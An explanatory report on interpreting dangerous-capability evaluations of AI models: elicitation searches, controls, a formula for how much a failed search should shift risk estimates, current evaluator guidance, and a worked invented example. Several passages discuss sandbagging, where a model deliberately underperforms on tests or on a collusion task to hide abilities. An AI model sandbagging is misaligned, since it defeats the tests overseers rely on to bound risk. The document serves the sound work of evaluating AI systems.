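Putting the missing information in the prompt had a much larger effect than any search. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered models hadn't learned the biology in training, but they did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt because they could read it and find the answer.

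## What an optimized score supports in a risk assessment

The filtered biology models could answer questions when given an abstract. Whether that is worrying depends on what the tester wants to conclude. Test scores usually serve as evidence for one of four claims, and performance that came from the input counts differently for each.

### Four claims

A company that wants to release a model without safeguards may claim that *the model cannot do the task*. This claim covers every input that someone might realistically give the model, so performance that comes from the input counts against it as much as performance that comes from the model. For example, anyone who can download a paper can paste its abstract into a prompt, so it would be wrong to say that the filtered biology models can't answer questions about published papers.

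The claim that a user could get the model to do a task requires only one working input and a person able to produce it. If the input contains some or all of the answer, the result matters only if the user would still need the model. Someone who already has a complete solution gains nothing by typing it in, but a novice who has only an abstract may gain something, because the model can explain what the novice can't follow.

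The claim that *the model would do it unaided* is about how often the behaviour occurs with ordinary, unoptimized prompts. Performance supplied by an optimized input is irrelevant to it, and so is a latent ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a model produces no harmful output in 520 independent prompts, the true rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. That limit applies only to prompts like the ones tested.

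Companies often test ability and willingness separately. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself. A *helpful-only* version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, fell well short of the necessary ability, and the normal version refused. The refusal shows only that the model wouldn't run such a campaign when asked in that way, so the evidence that it can't comes from the helpful-only version's failure.

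Finally, a tester may claim that *model A is better than model B*. Help from the input doesn't bias this comparison if both models get the same amount, but searches rarely help two models equally, and rankings can change with the optimizer.

### From a failed search to a limit on risk

To show that a model can't do a task, evaluators try hard to make it succeed, and if it still fails, they conclude that the risk is low. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines the assumptions behind this argument, which has roughly these steps:

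1. A measurable quantity captures the harm, such as the number of backdoors (hidden security holes) a model inserts into a company's code each month.
2. A test task resembles the dangerous task or contains easier parts of it, so a model that could do the dangerous task would do well on the test.
3. The evaluators get at least as much out of the model as any user would.
4. The model isn't holding back an ability that it would show outside the test.
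5. The model still scores poorly.
6. The evaluators can translate the poor score into an upper limit on the harm.

The limit holds only while the model and its surroundings stay the same.

Whether evaluators can match the users depends largely on labour and skill. Redwood Research gives the example of a team of 100 full-time contractors playing attackers. They probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might misuse the model, and are probably more skilled individually.

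Showing that the model isn't sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, is harder. Evaluators can fine-tune it on similar tasks, but this works only if a model that would sandbag on the test also does so during training, the training signal penalizes the sandbagging, and the training then removes it. Evaluators can instead prompt a helpful-only model. Helpfulness training probably removes a general reluctance to do dangerous tasks, because the reluctance appears often enough to be corrected, but the training could miss sandbagging confined to a few important tasks.

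Evaluators who make this argument need to separate elicitation from teaching only when the model passes. If it fails, help from the input can only have raised its score, so it can make the estimated limit on harm too high but not too low.

Kaur gives a formula for how much a failed search should change an evaluator's mind:

Λ = (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Here q₁ is the probability that the search succeeds if the model is dangerous, and q₀ is the same probability if the model is safe. After a failed search, the evaluator multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by Λ. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, one failure cuts the odds to a ninth of their previous value. If both are 0.9, the odds don't change, even though the search has a high success rate.

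Estimating q₁ requires a positive control. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build models that could serve as one but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them. A negative control can help with q₀, which is harder to estimate.

### Where the argument can fail

*The search may be too weak.* Evaluators often train a model on human solutions, but the model may do better with its own methods. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, for example, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants. Reinforcement learning lets a model find its own methods, but the model could deliberately avoid promising ones so that training never rewards them.

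Testing the search on password-locked models guards against some of these failures, but a model that learned to sandbag by itself might do so differently. Researchers also can't build a test around an ability they have no way to elicit.

*Users may search harder than the evaluators did.* A hired team may outmatch lone attackers, but it can't represent everyone who will experiment with a model once its weights are public. Better prompts and tools can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, according to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute. Redwood Research recommends repeating evaluations as methods improve, but this protects people only if the developer still controls the model and can respond to a bad result.

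Companies don't always explain why their own effort is enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's policy 50% on this point. The policy listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use, but did not connect them to the effort attackers were likely to make.

*Results on the test may not carry over to the real task.* Suppose evaluators train a model on five dangerous tasks and test it on five others. If the model sandbags only on a test task about colluding with other AI systems, training on the first five does nothing to discourage the sandbagging. Its failure on that task would then be weak evidence that it cannot collude.

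Success can be misleading too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in browser software. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than its predecessor on this version, so memory can't explain all of its success.

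*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests were not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want regulators to make developers state and defend their assumptions, including that the test tasks are valid and the elicitation is adequate. They argue that developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions well.

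### The cost of crediting a model with too much

Overestimating a model is the safer error when the aim is to rule out danger. The METR (2024) guidelines make it easier to discount a failure than a success. If a refusal or a software bug makes a model fail, evaluators may fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. They may rerun a task because a success looks undeserved only if they find a clear bug or a new human trial shows that the task is easier than they thought.

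OpenAI takes a similar approach to refusals. Astra answered 48.44% of questions correctly on a test that involves finding errors in laboratory procedures. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 63.46%. Excluding the refused questions would give about 57%. All three figures are above OpenAI's threshold of 36.4%, which it took from the scores of human experts, so how refusals were counted did not affect the conclusion.

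Adjusting scores for refusals can affect comparisons between models, because a model that refuses more often gets a larger bonus. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the system card, argues that the few large improvements in the card's biology results probably come from this adjustment.

Overestimating models also leads to needless restrictions. A company might delay a useful model or block legitimate biology questions because of a score that an untrained network could match. If the search contributes enough that every model passes, the test can't detect which model is more dangerous. METR says its protocol is meant to avoid being overly conservative.

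How much caution is reasonable depends on the stakes. In Kaur's analysis, the evidence has to bring Λ down to

τ = 1 / (L × O)

where L is the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and O is the odds, before testing, that the model is dangerous. If a dangerous release is 100 times as costly and the odds are even, failed searches must cut the odds to a hundredth. Three independent failures would be enough for the search that cuts them to a ninth each time. Independent means starting again from scratch, so a hundred prompts that each build on the last count as one trial.

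### Whether to use the strongest search

Attackers won't limit themselves to the methods an evaluator considers fair. A model's failure under a strong search is also much better evidence of safety than failure under a weak one. Suppose a search succeeds on 99.9% of dangerous models but also on 85% of safe ones, because it can teach a model the task. By Kaur's formula, one failure cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to 1/150 of their previous value.

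One success with the same search raises the odds that the model is dangerous by only about 18%, because most safe models would have passed too. A strong search also takes substantial resources, and its result doesn't show how the model behaves with ordinary prompts. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* accepts weak elicitation for early models, as long as the developer is running the full evaluation by the time a model reaches a dangerous level.

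The strongest available search is a good choice when evaluators expect the model to fail and want to rule out danger. If the model passes, they need controls or a narrower search that can't supply the answers itself. For comparing products, a modest search with the same budget for each model, along with scores from plain prompts, will usually be more informative.

### What evaluators do now

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, contains the most specific rules about data. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its guidance builds on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices from NIST, the US standards agency.

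The network recommends dividing test items into three separate sets: two to five items for exploration, typically 70% to 80% of the items for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score only. It calls tuning on the final set one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The guidance does not cover how to interpret the results.

| Guidance | Held-out items | Search budget | Controls |
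|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Separate development and test sets | No fixed budget, but evaluators must deal with all major types of failure, or the top five if new ones keep appearing | A check on a reference model; a password-locked model is optional |
| AI Security Institute | Attention to data leakage and to differences between training and test data | No figure in its published summary, but researchers report failed attempts as well as successful ones | A suitable baseline |
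| International Network | Three separate sets | No fixed budget, but evaluators record every change and discarded setting | Human or AI baselines, depending on the purpose |

None of the three calls for repeating the search on an untrained model, but METR offers a practical way to separate elicitation from teaching. Evaluators may add facts that would help on every task, such as the date or how the tools work. If the model fails because it lacks a hint specific to one task, that still counts as a failure. METR described its guidelines as informed guesses because it had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

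System cards from 2026 describe some of the same precautions. Anthropic again used a helpful-only version to test a later model, Mythos 5.1, on influence campaigns. OpenAI used unpublished laboratory data for several biology tests and reported simple baselines for some of them. In one test, Astra received 5,000 labelled virus sequences and predicted how well 1,100 others would assemble into working particles. It scored 0.528, where 1 is a perfect ranking, while a simple method based on an open protein model scored 0.288. The baseline matters because any method could use the information in the labelled sequences.

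OpenAI's expert-led hacking tests limited how much the input could help Astra. The experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but they couldn't give it ideas or steer its research. Astra received a goal, the target's source code and standard tools, and could run up to 64 copies of itself as helpers. It took 29 hours to build a working attack on a version of a browser that lacked some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The result is strong evidence of Astra's own ability, because the experts didn't help it develop the attack.

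### An invented example

Suppose a company tests a new model on 500 held-out questions about breaking into computer networks, each with four options. It treats a score of 50% as a sign of danger. Using 2,000 other labelled questions, it searches for a soft prompt, and it runs the same search on an untrained copy and on an older model. All of these figures are invented:

| Model and input | Score |
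|---|---|
| New model, plain prompt | 30% |
| New model, optimized prompt | 62% |
| Untrained copy, same search | 27% |
| Older model, same search | 35% |
| Guessing | 25% |

With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about two points.

The company can't claim that the new model is unable to do the task, because the model passed the danger level. It also can't easily attribute the score to the prompt. Searching with the same labelled questions barely helped the untrained copy, though the search may not work on random weights. The older model is a better control because it can read the questions, and it reached only 35%. Most of the new model's gain therefore probably came from ability it already had.

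A user could reach the optimized score, but only with access to the weights, a similar set of labelled questions and enough computing power. If the company keeps the weights private, it should repeat the search for optimized inputs using written prompts.

The model scores 30% unaided, slightly better than guessing, and the 62% score doesn't change that. Neither score shows whether the model would choose to attack a network.

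The new model also appears better than the older one, scoring 27 points higher after the same search. The company should check that the search worked properly on both models and report the older model's score with the plain prompt.

Now suppose the untrained copy had scored 55% and everything else stayed the same.

The company still can't claim that the new model is unable to do the task. But a network with random weights has also passed the danger level, so passing is no longer a sign of danger. The new model may know a great deal about hacking or very little, and subtracting 55 from 62 doesn't show which, because the prompt may have supplied answers that the model already knew. The company needs a narrower search, or new questions on topics that the 2,000 labelled ones don't cover.

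A user could still get 62% from the new model, but anyone with the labelled questions could get 55% from random weights. This test therefore gives little evidence that the new model makes an attacker more capable. The labelled questions may be more useful to an attacker than the new model.

The claim about unaided performance doesn't change, because it rests on the plain prompt.

The comparison with the older model is no longer reliable. After the same search, the older model scored 20 points lower than an untrained network, which suggests that the search failed on it. The 27-point gap between the two trained models may therefore reflect differences in how well the search worked rather than in what the models can do.

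### What to report

Without a description of how the tester elicited it, a claim about a capability is really about a testing configuration, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) points out. Published reports often leave out even simpler details. In nine company disclosures, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful cases and the exact number of trials. To let readers work through a score as in the example, a report should state:

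- which of the four claims the score supports, and what score would count as dangerous
- the exact model version, its tools and safeguards, the number of attempts per item, and how the grader treated refusals
- the scores with a plain prompt and with the optimized input, with the number of held-out items and the margin of error
- how the tester divided the items, and whether the held-out ones cover new topics
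- the search method and budget, including labelled examples, candidates, computing time and discarded settings
- the optimized input itself, or its type and size if publishing it would be dangerous
- the results of the same search on untrained or weaker models, with the number of runs, and the score of a simple baseline
- how often the search succeeds on a model known to have the ability
- who could realistically carry out a similar search, and what access they would need
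- which changes in the model, its tools or public methods would call for a new test
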